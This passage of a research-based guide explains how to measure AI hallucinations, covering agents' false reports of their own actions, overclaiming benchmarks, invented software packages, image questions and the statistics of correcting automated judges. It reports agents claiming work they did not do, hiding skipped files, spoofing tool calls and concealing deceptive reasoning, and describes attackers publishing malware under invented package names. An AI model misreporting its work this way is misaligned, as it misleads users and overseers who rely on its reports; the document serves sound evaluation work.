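The agent then reports that it refunded the full $80, cancelled the duplicate and emailed Dana to confirm. Two of its four calls were faulty. Step 2 calls an invented tool, and step 4 uses an invented argument, since nobody gave the agent that address. In its report, the agent misstates the refund and claims a cancellation that never happened. The third claim is harder to grade because an email did go out, but nothing in the log shows that it went to Dana, so the claim is unsupported.

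A program can find the faulty calls with little help. *StateMirror* (2026) screened 80,036 runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls. The harness had already rejected 4,880 of them, and the rest failed when they ran. That averages 12 hallucinated calls per 100 runs, but the share of runs affected may be lower because one run can contain several. The count leaves out invented arguments that happen to work, such as Dana's address.

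Checking the report takes more judgement. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a simple rule, which marks a run as fabricated if no tool returned any output but the final answer asserts a result from a tool. This rule would pass the report about Dana, because three of the four calls returned something. Searching the log for keywords is no more reliable. In an example from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported that all tests passed. Its log held twelve actions, and every command it ran was a text search through the test files. The word "test" would have appeared throughout the log, although the agent had run no tests.

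### What agents get wrong in real work

Public attention to models' false reports about their own actions grew in April 2025, when the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run some, and in one case it said it had done so on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside the chat. Newer models still make false claims of this kind.

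The best estimate from ordinary use comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly sampled sessions from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared one report from each session with the record of the work before it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. The precision and recall they published for their detector imply that about one in five of the checkable claims in these reports was unfaithful.

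Outright invention of an action seems to be a small part of this. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 other claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Only 3.8% misstated what the agent had done or when. In 69%, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request concerned. Another reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check that described the old version. (Claims that users notice and agents admit may not be typical of the rest.)

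A test that only looks for a push, or a health check, in the log would pass both reports. The tester has to check that the log matches the report on the action, the object it acted on, and the version or moment it applied to. Spelling this out for a judge appears to help. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the specific patterns they had found, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. When they asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims in the report, it caught 60% and raised more false alarms.

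### Tests that provoke the error

Benchmark designers create situations where errors are likely, because they can't wait for errors to turn up. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such situations from existing agent tests. They let an agent work until it reached a risky moment, then saved a snapshot of everything it had seen up to that point. Each model under test receives the same snapshot and has to produce only the next action. In one snapshot, the agent has to send a password to Mark, but its last click failed and the chat window still shows Mike. A model that assumes the click worked sends the password to the wrong person.

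Zhang and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if it conflicts with the instructions, the history of the session, or what the screen currently shows. Clicking a button that doesn't exist counts, but opening the wrong page because the software is unfamiliar is treated as an ordinary error. Among the models with complete results, the share of hallucinated actions ran from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. It was highest, at 41% to 65%, when the user's goal was impossible, and at most 15% when the distraction was a pop-up. These models are long out of date, but the snapshot method is still useful because it gives every model the same test. It covers only one step, so it can't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake or what it would have told the user.

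*AgentHallu* (2026) contains complete runs from seven agents, but only runs on which several judge models disagreed. It is therefore good for testing detectors but can't be used to estimate how often agents hallucinate.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests the agent's final report directly. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a set of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service, and to report how it scoped the review. The task is long but feasible, and nothing is broken. A program then checks the log and counts a file as touched if at least one line that appears only in that file reached the agent. This standard is generous, since an agent could touch a 500-line file by reading one line.

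Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. A judge sorted those incomplete runs into three groups. In 409 the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 213 it kept quiet about the gap, and in 152 it admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the false claims and the silences together misleading, which gives 80% of incomplete runs. Here are four of the twelve models, with 100 runs each:

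| Model | All files touched | Admitted the gap | Silent | False claim | Misleading, share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |

Counting only explicit false claims would rank Grok 4.6 as by far the most honest of the four. It made few such claims because it usually left coverage out of its report. A user who asked for a full review will assume there were no gaps if the report mentions none, so the results should include both explicit false claims and omissions of coverage.

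The false claims also hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58% of them, against 32% in runs where it touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the files.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues enlarged the file sets and spread the evidence across them partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made its results look worse. Still, the results show that an agent's report of what it covered needs checking on long, dull tasks, which are the ones people most want to delegate. Requiring six of the models to use subagents didn't fix this. More runs covered every file, but in 83% to 100% of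 the runs that still fell short, depending on the model, the agent didn't disclose the gap.

### What the developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by training the model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting this. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access, 17% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. When a browsing tool was switched off or returned errors, 11% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's.

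OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats both kinds of test. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and it failed to mention an unavailable search tool ten times as often. These ratios show which model is better but not how often either one fails, since a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty and left out the standing instructions that normally discourage it, so even the underlying rates would not apply to its products.

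The same card also reports a simulation that is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write a new final turn, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Low-severity flags, which include overstated confidence and overclaimed success, fell from 19.5% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% with Astra. This drop of about 30% is much smaller than the differences on the provoked tests, although the flags also cover other misbehaviour.

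The improvement from training on impossible tasks may also be narrow. The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI adopted this training, yet on OverclaimBench they were misleading in 94% of incomplete runs. A model that admits a tool is broken may still not admit that it skipped some files, so a suite needs to test for both.

### Error or deception?

OpenAI lists its results under "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Other definitions depend on what the model believes. Researchers at Anthropic call a model honest if what it writes is truthful to the best of its knowledge. Under that definition, an agent that read "3 failed" and reported success has lied, while one that never saw the test results and assumed the tests passed has made an error.

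The log can partly separate these two cases because it records whether the contradicting output reached the model. It can't show how the model interpreted that output, and a model may overlook a line in a long one. Halstead and Westover note that when a model without visible reasoning claims to have done a task that was beyond it, hallucination, sycophancy and deliberate deception could each explain the claim. In o3-mini, they found reasoning that revealed an intention to deceive, but such evidence is getting scarcer. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating material in its reasoning, and that honest mistakes can be hard to tell from strategic ones from actions alone.

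An operator can count false reports without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive. Dana is missing $20 either way, and the immediate remedy is still to check each report against the log. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition for this reason and ask only whether the reported work took place. Intent does matter for predicting what happens next, because better tools and clearer outputs should reduce honest errors, while a model that deceives might learn to evade the check. An operator can label every entry a false report and record whether the contradicting evidence was in the model's context. A growing number of reports that contradict such evidence is a reason to investigate further.

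All of this assumes a log that the agent can't alter. An investigation by the evaluation group METR, cited by Smyth and colleagues, found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The harness should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't access it.

### Packages that do not exist

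Programmers usually install some ready-made code, in bundles called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code may tell the user to install a package that nobody has published.

Spracklen and colleagues made the standard measurement of invented packages in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript, collected the package names from the install commands, and also asked the models which packages the code needed. They looked up every name in the package registries. At least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. In total, the models invented 205,474 distinct names.

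The rate is calculated per package rather than per answer. If each answer names three packages, and each package has a 5.2% chance of being invented, about 15% of answers contain at least one invented package.

An invented package name usually just causes an error message, but anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can ask a popular model for code, note the packages it invents, and publish malware under one of those names. A programmer who later follows the model's advice to use that package installs the malware. This attack depends on models inventing the same name again, which they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented package and reran each one ten times, and 43% of the invented names came back every time. A tester should therefore run each prompt several times and report the recurring names separately, since those are the most useful to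 an attacker.

Those rates are for models from 2024 and earlier. Newer measurements use a broader definition, so they can't show whether invented packages have become rarer. HalluHard's code test, for example, also counts invented functions in real packages, which an attacker can't exploit by registering a package name.

The registry check will pass a package that an attacker has already published, so a tester should compare names with a dated copy of the registry and look closely at any package that is only a few weeks old. The check will also reject some real packages, because the name in the code can differ from the name in the registry. For example, a Python program imports "yaml", but the user installs "PyYAML". An operator's internal packages aren't in any public registry, so they need their own list. For functions, the quickest check is to run the code with the package versions that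 the operator uses.

### Questions about images

FACTS Multimodal, the image test in Google's FACTS suite, has about 1,500 questions, ranging from naming an object to reading a chart. For each question, people listed relevant facts and marked as essential the ones a satisfactory answer needs. A judge model then checks whether the response includes the essential facts (coverage) and whether it avoids contradicting the list, common knowledge or the image (no-contradiction). A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

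In one question, Cheng and colleagues show a photograph of an orange locomotive and ask what it is and what year it was introduced. The two essential facts are that it is number 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway and that it was introduced in 1949. The response they print identifies the locomotive correctly but gives 1939 as the year the model line came out and 1945 as the year this unit was built. It fails because it covers only one essential fact and its dates contradict the other.

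The model read this picture correctly. If the list is right, its mistake was about a date, which it had to recall from memory. (The question is also slightly ambiguous, since "introduced" could refer to the model line.) In another example, the response describes a painted alphabet and covers all four essential facts, but fails because it misreads the image, placing the artist's signature in white inside the mural when it is in black below the mural. FACTS Multimodal deliberately tests image reading and recall together, but an operator whose product reads invoices cares mostly about image reading, and should label each failure as one or the other.

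The separate verdicts reveal more than the accuracy score:

| Model | Accurate | Coverage | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 57.8% | 32.0% |

The 2.8-point gap in accuracy between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could easily be chance, but the two models fail in different ways. Subtracting the accurate responses from each verdict shows that 20.8% of Gemini's responses covered the essential facts but contradicted something, compared with 15.8% of GPT-5's. Another 11.9% of Gemini's responses and 20.6% of GPT-5's contradicted nothing but left out too much. Gemini's fuller answers might suit a tool that describes photographs to blind users for everyday purposes. An insurer that drafts damage reports from photographs would probably prefer GPT-5, because an adjuster can ask about a missing detail more easily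 than spot a false one. Measuring coverage alone would miss that Grok 4, which covers almost as much as GPT-5, contradicts something in 68% of its responses.

### Taking the image away

A model can also describe an image that isn't there, such as when a user forgets to attach a file or an upload fails. OpenAI tested this for the GPT-5 system card by deleting all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The right response is to point out that the image is missing. o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning model did so 9% of the time.

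The test takes very little work to build, since any set of image questions will do. As in the test with edited documents, it needs a companion set, which is the same questions with their images. Correct answers without the image again suggest guessing or memory. An operator can add variations that its own users produce, such as a blank page, a photograph too blurred to read, or a picture of the wrong product.

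### Where an operator has to write its own tests

Coding agents have the most public tests, because their logs are plentiful and programs can check their work. There are fewer tests for agents that book travel, update patient records or handle refunds. No public test can include an operator's private tools, scanned forms, product photographs or in-house code.

To test an agent, the operator can start with 50 real tasks and run each one four times in a copy of the operator's system: once with every tool working, once with one tool returning an error, once with that tool returning nothing, and once with it returning only half of the records. The tester knows in advance what an accurate report would contain in each case. The last condition is probably the hardest, because there is no error message and the agent has to notice the text "showing 20 of 40" in the output. If the agent reports on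 20 customers as though they were all of them, the log will show that it had received the correct total.

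## How far can an automated judge be trusted?

Almost every score in the last three sections comes from an automated judge. Judges sometimes pass false answers, which makes the model look better than it is, and sometimes flag correct ones, which makes it look worse. To find out how often each error happens, people grade a sample of the same answers by hand and compare their grades with the judge's.

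Two rates describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes. (Some papers measure correct answers instead of hallucinated ones, which swaps the two names.)

### Published checks

Automated judges are most accurate on short answers. For the short questions in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues report that their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was 96.67% accurate at recognising abstentions and 95.56% accurate at deciding whether an answer was correct. They don't report how many answers they used to measure this. They also checked a sample of 250 reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

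On long answers, the HalluLens verdicts matched human ones for only 76.8% of 500 claims. A judge of short answers just has to compare a name or a date with the reference. For a long answer, a program first has to find evidence for each claim, and for 15.4% of the claims it failed to retrieve evidence that people could find in Wikipedia. Sometimes the verdict was right anyway. When the search found nothing useful on whether human hair is made of keratin, for example, the judge probably relied on what it had learned in training.

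Automated judges' reliability on image questions falls in between. Cheng and colleagues compared their judge for contradictions with people who had checked each response sentence by sentence. It found 78.3% of the contradictory responses and passed 82.3% of those without contradictions. Their judge for coverage found 82.6% of the incomplete responses but passed only 64.2% of the complete ones.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as macro F1 scores of 78.2 for contradictions and 72.3 for coverage. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the bad answers and one for the good ones. It is useful for choosing between judges, but correcting a score for a judge's errors requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

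### When a judge with high accuracy misses most errors

For version 2 of FACTS Grounding, the document test, Google replaced the judges and slightly changed their instructions. Cheng and colleagues tested the old and new judges on 320 responses that people had rated. The published percentages imply that 68 of these responses were ungrounded, meaning they contained an unsupported claim. The counts below are also inferred from those percentages.

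| Judge | Version of the test | Caught, of 68 ungrounded | Passed, of 252 grounded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 249 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 223 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 198 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 210 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 183 | 71.6% |

The most accurate combination of judge and instructions that Cheng and colleagues tried used Gemini 1.5 Pro, yet it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Most of the responses were grounded, so a judge that passed every response would have been 78.8% accurate. Cheng and colleagues chose the new judges by macro F1, which gives the small group of ungrounded responses as much weight as the large group of grounded ones.

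The new judges catch more than twice as many ungrounded responses, but they also wrongly fail more grounded ones. If 20% of a model's responses are ungrounded, the model would score about 86% with the average error rates of the three old judges and about 71% with those of the two new ones. The responses are the same, so a 15-point drop between versions could come entirely from the change in judges.

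The new judges wrongly failed 22% of the grounded responses on average. If they err as often on current models, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. The best of the fifteen models in the FACTS table scored 74.2%, so models may have less room to improve on this test than the gap to 100% suggests.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests that give false positives and false negatives. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

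Let h be the true share of hallucinated answers, f the share that the judge flags, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the hallucinated answers, and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the clean ones, so

f = Se·h + (1 − Sp)(1 − h).

Solving for h gives the correction:

h = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With the contradiction judge's figures, a flagged rate of 40% implies a true rate of (0.40 + 0.823 − 1) / (0.783 + 0.823 − 1), or about 37%. A flagged rate of 20% implies a true rate of about 4%. The second correction is much larger because the judge flags 17.7% of clean responses, and these false alarms would make up most of the 20%.

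This judge overstates the true rate when that rate is below about 45% and understates it when the rate is higher. On the image test, the judge found contradictions in 35.3% of GPT-5's responses and 68% of Grok 4's. The formula lowers the first figure to about 29% and raises the second to about 83%, which widens the gap from 33 points to 54. This correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models, which may not be true.

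An operator can also use the first equation to set a threshold for the judge's verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) derives this threshold from the highest failure rate the operator will tolerate. If the operator tolerates contradictions in up to 10% of responses, the threshold for this judge is 0.177 + 0.606 × 0.10, or 23.8% of responses flagged. An operator that compared the flagged rate directly with its 10% limit would reject every model, because this judge flags 17.7% of responses even when none contains a contradiction.

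An imperfect judge can still be useful when a bound on the success rate is enough. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge of automatically merged code on 292 human-labelled cases. The judge accepted no bad results but recognised only 64.6% of the acceptable ones, so a success rate based on its verdicts is a lower bound. But the test doesn't rule out false acceptances. If half of the 292 cases were bad, the judge could still accept about 2% of bad results.

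### Why rare errors are the hard case

False alarms come from correct answers, so they matter most when nearly all the answers are correct. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 95.56%, about as good as the HalluLens judge, grades 1,000 answers, of which 30 are wrong. It flags about 29 of the wrong answers and 43 of the 970 correct ones. It therefore flags 7.2% of the answers when only 3% are wrong, and three in five flags are false alarms.

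The remedy that takes the least work is to have people check every flagged answer. In this example, they would check 72 answers instead of 1,000, which removes the false alarms. The operator then divides the 29 confirmed errors by the sensitivity to account for those the judge missed. The estimate changes little here if the sensitivity is imprecise. Assuming 90%, for example, would give an error rate of 3.2% instead of 3.0%.

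### Uncertainty in the judge's own error rates

The correction uses a sensitivity and a specificity that come from a limited number of human labels, and this uncertainty widens the interval around the result. If n is the number of judged answers, m₁ the number of hallucinated answers in the human-labelled set and m₀ the number of clean ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + h²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − h)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

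The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval slightly for small samples. In their simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while an interval based on the raw verdicts hardly ever contained it.

Suppose the contradiction judge flags 40% of 1,000 responses, and its error rates are estimated from 300 human labels, 110 contradictory and 190 clean. Treating the verdicts as correct would give a margin of 3 points around 40%. The formula gives a corrected rate of 37% with a margin of 8.9 points. If the judge flags 20%, the corrected rate is 4% with a margin of 9.5 points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 13%. Grading more answers with the judge would barely reduce this margin, since even an unlimited number would leave it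 at 8.6 points.

An operator with 300 human labels from a random sample of the responses could ignore the judge and use the labels alone. If 37% of the responses were contradictory, the labels would give a margin of error of 5.5 points, which is narrower than the correction gives. Lee and colleagues found that a judge that is equally good at both tasks but right less than 85% of the time never beats the same number of human labels, whatever the true error rate. A judge that is right 95.56% of the time beats them when the true rate is between about 5% and 95%.

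Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None was good enough to beat human labels there, though GPT-4.1 mini already was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Both benchmarks involve preferences, so an operator still has to do this calculation for hallucinations in its own product.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the judge's verdicts on many answers with human labels for a few of them. It takes the share of all answers that the judge flagged and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the labelled ones.

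Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers as wrong. People label a random 300 and find 24 wrong (8%), while the judge flagged 39 of the same 300 (13%). The judge's rate was 5 points too high on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 12% − 5%, or 7%.

The refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to

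estimate = human rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ picks the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to 0 for a poor judge. To calculate it, the tester also needs to know how often the judge and the people agreed. If 18 of the 39 answers that the judge flagged were really wrong, λ is about 0.43. The methods then compare as follows:

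| Method | Estimated error rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | 0.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 6.5% | 4.7 points |
| 300 human labels alone | 8.0% | 3.1 points |
| Original method (λ = 1) | 7.0% | 3.4 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.43) | 7.6% | 2.6 points |

The judge's estimate looks by far the most precise when it is used alone, but it is too high. Of the other four methods, PPI++ has the smallest margin of error, and using it improves precision as much as adding about 120 human labels would.

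PPI++ depends on fresh labels, however. Suppose the operator releases a new version whose true error rate is 24%, and keeps using the old labels. The judge now flags about 24% of answers. PPI++ estimates only 12.6%, because it puts more than half of its weight on the 8% error rate from the old human labels, while the Rogan-Gladen correction correctly gives 24%. Lee and colleagues prefer that correction because it remains valid when the true rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

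*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that many versions of prediction-powered inference also require that earlier results don't influence which answers people label. Labels for answers that users complained about help find bugs but would bias this estimate.

### The same judge on different models

Reusing one set of human labels for several models saves money, but it assumes that the judge is equally reliable on all of them. Fiedler tested this assumption on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The models were Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and one of the two judges was Mistral Large. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

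The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared labels made this worse, widening the gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49, because Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma than at grading Qwen. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by J, so a mismatch between the models has a larger effect when J is small.

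PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. No method handled this case well. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each model, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between the models.

Sharing labels between two models can mislead even when their values of J are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and J did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. An operator choosing between two models should therefore label answers from both.

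### Bias towards a judge's own family, and sensitivity to wording

One reason a judge may treat models differently is that models tend to favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues give this as their reason for using judges from two companies on the document test. Those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third of the fifteen models on the test they graded. Their high ranks could be due to bias, or a model that reads documents carefully could be good at both answering and judging. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o3 came only 11th and 14th, so having a judge from the same company did not guarantee a good score.

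In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the short questions and their reference answers, graded the responses, and was also one of the models under test. The judge has less room for bias here than in a test without reference answers, because it only has to compare two short phrases. An operator can check for bias by using the human labels to calculate the judge's false-alarm rate for each model. If the judge flags 5% of clean answers from its own model family and 12% of those from other models, its ranking can't be trusted without correction.

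*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists other known biases, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and to the order in which two answers appear. A tester can deal with order by running each comparison both ways round, but wording is harder to deal with. When Cheng and colleagues slightly changed the instructions for the document test, GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses instead of 19, but it also wrongly failed 69 grounded responses instead of 18. With the same change, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught only 7 ungrounded responses instead of 23. The tester therefore has to repeat the validation if either the model or the instructions change.

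### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but people make mistakes and disagree with one another. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a re-check of doubtful labels in HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, replaced 28 of 240 labels. Probability estimates from a judge called JEV scored better than a comparison judge's against the original labels, but worse against the revised ones. The re-check covered selected items, so it doesn't show how many labels are wrong in HaluEval as a whole.

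The same paper examines fifteen items from JudgeBench, a test for judges, on which both of its judges contradicted the label. A human check confirmed the label for four items and the judges' choice for one. The other ten had no single right choice, in most cases because both answers were acceptable. Disagreement is probably even more common over matters of taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, but there is no way to tell how many of the disagreements were errors by the judge.

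Wrong labels matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a judge is perfect, but 5% of the labels are wrong in a set with equal numbers of good and bad answers. Its sensitivity and specificity will each appear to be 95%. If it correctly flags 6% of a product's answers, the correction lowers the figure to about 1%. Two people should label each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The operator should publish the disagreement rate because it limits how accurately anyone can measure the judge.

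### One judge or several?

FACTS Parametric, the memory test, uses a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which grades each response three times, and the score is the average. Cheng and colleagues compared this with a panel that took one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4. The two methods ranked the models in the same order, so they kept the single judge because it is simpler. Averaging repeated grades reduces random variation, but it can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

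A panel would be much more accurate if its members made unrelated errors. The majority vote of three judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would then be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Real judges, however, tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases where a cheaper kind of judge was confident but wrong according to the label. The median verdict of three language models matched that judge's answer in 82 to 84 of them, depending on the setting. Some of these may be errors in the labels, as in JudgeBench, but a panel that agrees with the cheaper judge so often adds little information. Confident errors are also a problem for schemes that send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge, because the stronger judge never sees them.

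Averaging two judges' pass rates, as FACTS Grounding does, also averages their biases instead of removing them. Alternatively, failing a response only when both judges flag it reduces false alarms but misses more errors, while failing it when either judge flags it has the opposite effect.

For short answers with a reference, one strong judge is enough. For documents and long answers, a second judge from another company is worth adding to check for family bias. After that, an operator will probably gain more from paying for human labels than for a third judge.

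### Changing the judge

A developer may update or withdraw the model that an operator uses as its judge, and better judges keep coming out. The operator should therefore record the judge's exact model version, instructions and settings, and keep the human-labelled answers. As long as the product hasn't changed, the operator can then measure a new judge's error rates on the same answers without any new human labelling.

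Suppose the true error rate is 6.5%. The judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 92.4%, flags 12% of answers. A new judge with 90% on both measures flags about 15%. A chart of the flagged rate would therefore show a 3-point rise on the day the judge changed, although the product is no worse. Correcting each figure for its judge's sensitivity and specificity gives 6.5% in both cases. The operator should run the two judges side by side for at least one period and mark the change on the chart.

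## How do you choose the tests and assemble the suite?

An operator can assemble a suite in six steps:

1. List everything the product does.
2. Mark the families of hallucination that can occur in it and estimate the harm of each.
3. For each of those families, choose one public test for comparing models and write one private test from the operator's own material.
4. Pair each measure of error with a measure of over-refusal or completeness.
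5. Run the private tests with the product's real prompt, documents and tools.
6. Record all versions and settings, and keep them fixed.

Our example is an invented British travel insurer whose assistant answers customers' questions from 40 policy documents, cites the clause each answer is based on, and files claims through a tool.

### What can go wrong, and how much it matters

Five of the eight families can occur in this product:

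| Family | Example | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied documents | The assistant says a policy covers skiing injuries, but the policy excludes them | High: the customer travels without cover |
| Things that don't exist or can't be known | It describes a cruise extension that the insurer never sold | High, for the same reason |
| Recall from memory | It gets a country's entry rules wrong | Medium: the customer may buy the wrong cover |
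| Citations | It cites clause 7.2, which is about luggage | Medium: few customers will check |
| Reports of actions | It says it has filed a claim, but the tool returned an error | Very high: the customer may miss the deadline |

The assistant doesn't write code, accept images or give long answers from memory, so the insurer leaves out the tests for those tasks. If the insurer later lets customers send photographs of receipts, it will need to add an image test before launching that feature.

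An assistant can realistically make errors of recall even when it has the right documents. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked general chatbots about travel insurance for people with medical conditions, without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. In another Which? test, ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states, which is untrue for UK residents because they don't need a visa. The insurer decides that its assistant should never answer such questions from memory. That makes them questions that the policies don't settle, like the one about the cruise extension, so one test can cover both.

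### Public and private tests

That leaves four tests, each with two measures:

| Family | Public test | Private test | Error | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied documents | FACTS Grounding v2 | 600 questions that the policies answer | Contradicts the policy or adds to it | Declines, or omits a condition that matters |
| Nonexistent or unknowable | FaithEval, unanswerable items | 300 questions that the policies don't settle, each with an answerable twin | Gives a specific answer anyway | Declines the twin |
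| Citations | HalluHard, legal questions | One citation from each answer to the 600 questions | The clause doesn't exist or doesn't support the answer | Gives no citation |
| Reports of actions | OverclaimBench | 400 different claims, filed in a copy of the claims system | The report doesn't match the log | Fails to file a claim that it could have filed |

A good public test uses the same kind of source as the product, reports wrong answers and abstentions separately, and is still hard enough to tell models apart. The first two tests in the table fit the insurer well. The other two are the nearest available but fit less closely, because HalluHard's citations lead to web pages and OverclaimBench is about reviewing files.

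The insurer can use public tests to narrow a dozen models down to two or three, often from published scores alone. It can also use them to check its own test setup. If it runs a public test on a model with the published settings and gets a very different score, it has probably set something up wrong. The insurer then uses the private tests to decide whether a release goes out, because only those tests contain its own policies and tools.

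To write the main private test, the insurer draws 15 sections at random from each policy document. A claims handler writes one question per section in the words a customer would use, along with a reference answer. A second handler answers the question without seeing the reference, and the two resolve any disagreement. Expert labour is the main expense in such tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a dataset of 510 labelled contracts that cost about $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. The insurer's questions cost much less because each covers only one section and the handlers already know the policies.

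The suite should include some questions whose correct answers differ between policies. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The insurer's assistant could similarly apply the 2026 policy to a customer who bought the 2024 one.

The paired measures stop an assistant from passing by saying very little. The measure for omitted conditions matters even if the assistant answers every question. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a study by the Open Data Institute that used more than 22,000 prompts about British public services. The models rarely admitted that they didn't know an answer, and their long replies often made the key facts hard to find. A customer who reads that a policy covers lost phones, but misses that the loss must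 be reported to the police within 24 hours, is no better off than one who got a wrong answer.

### Testing the product as customers use it

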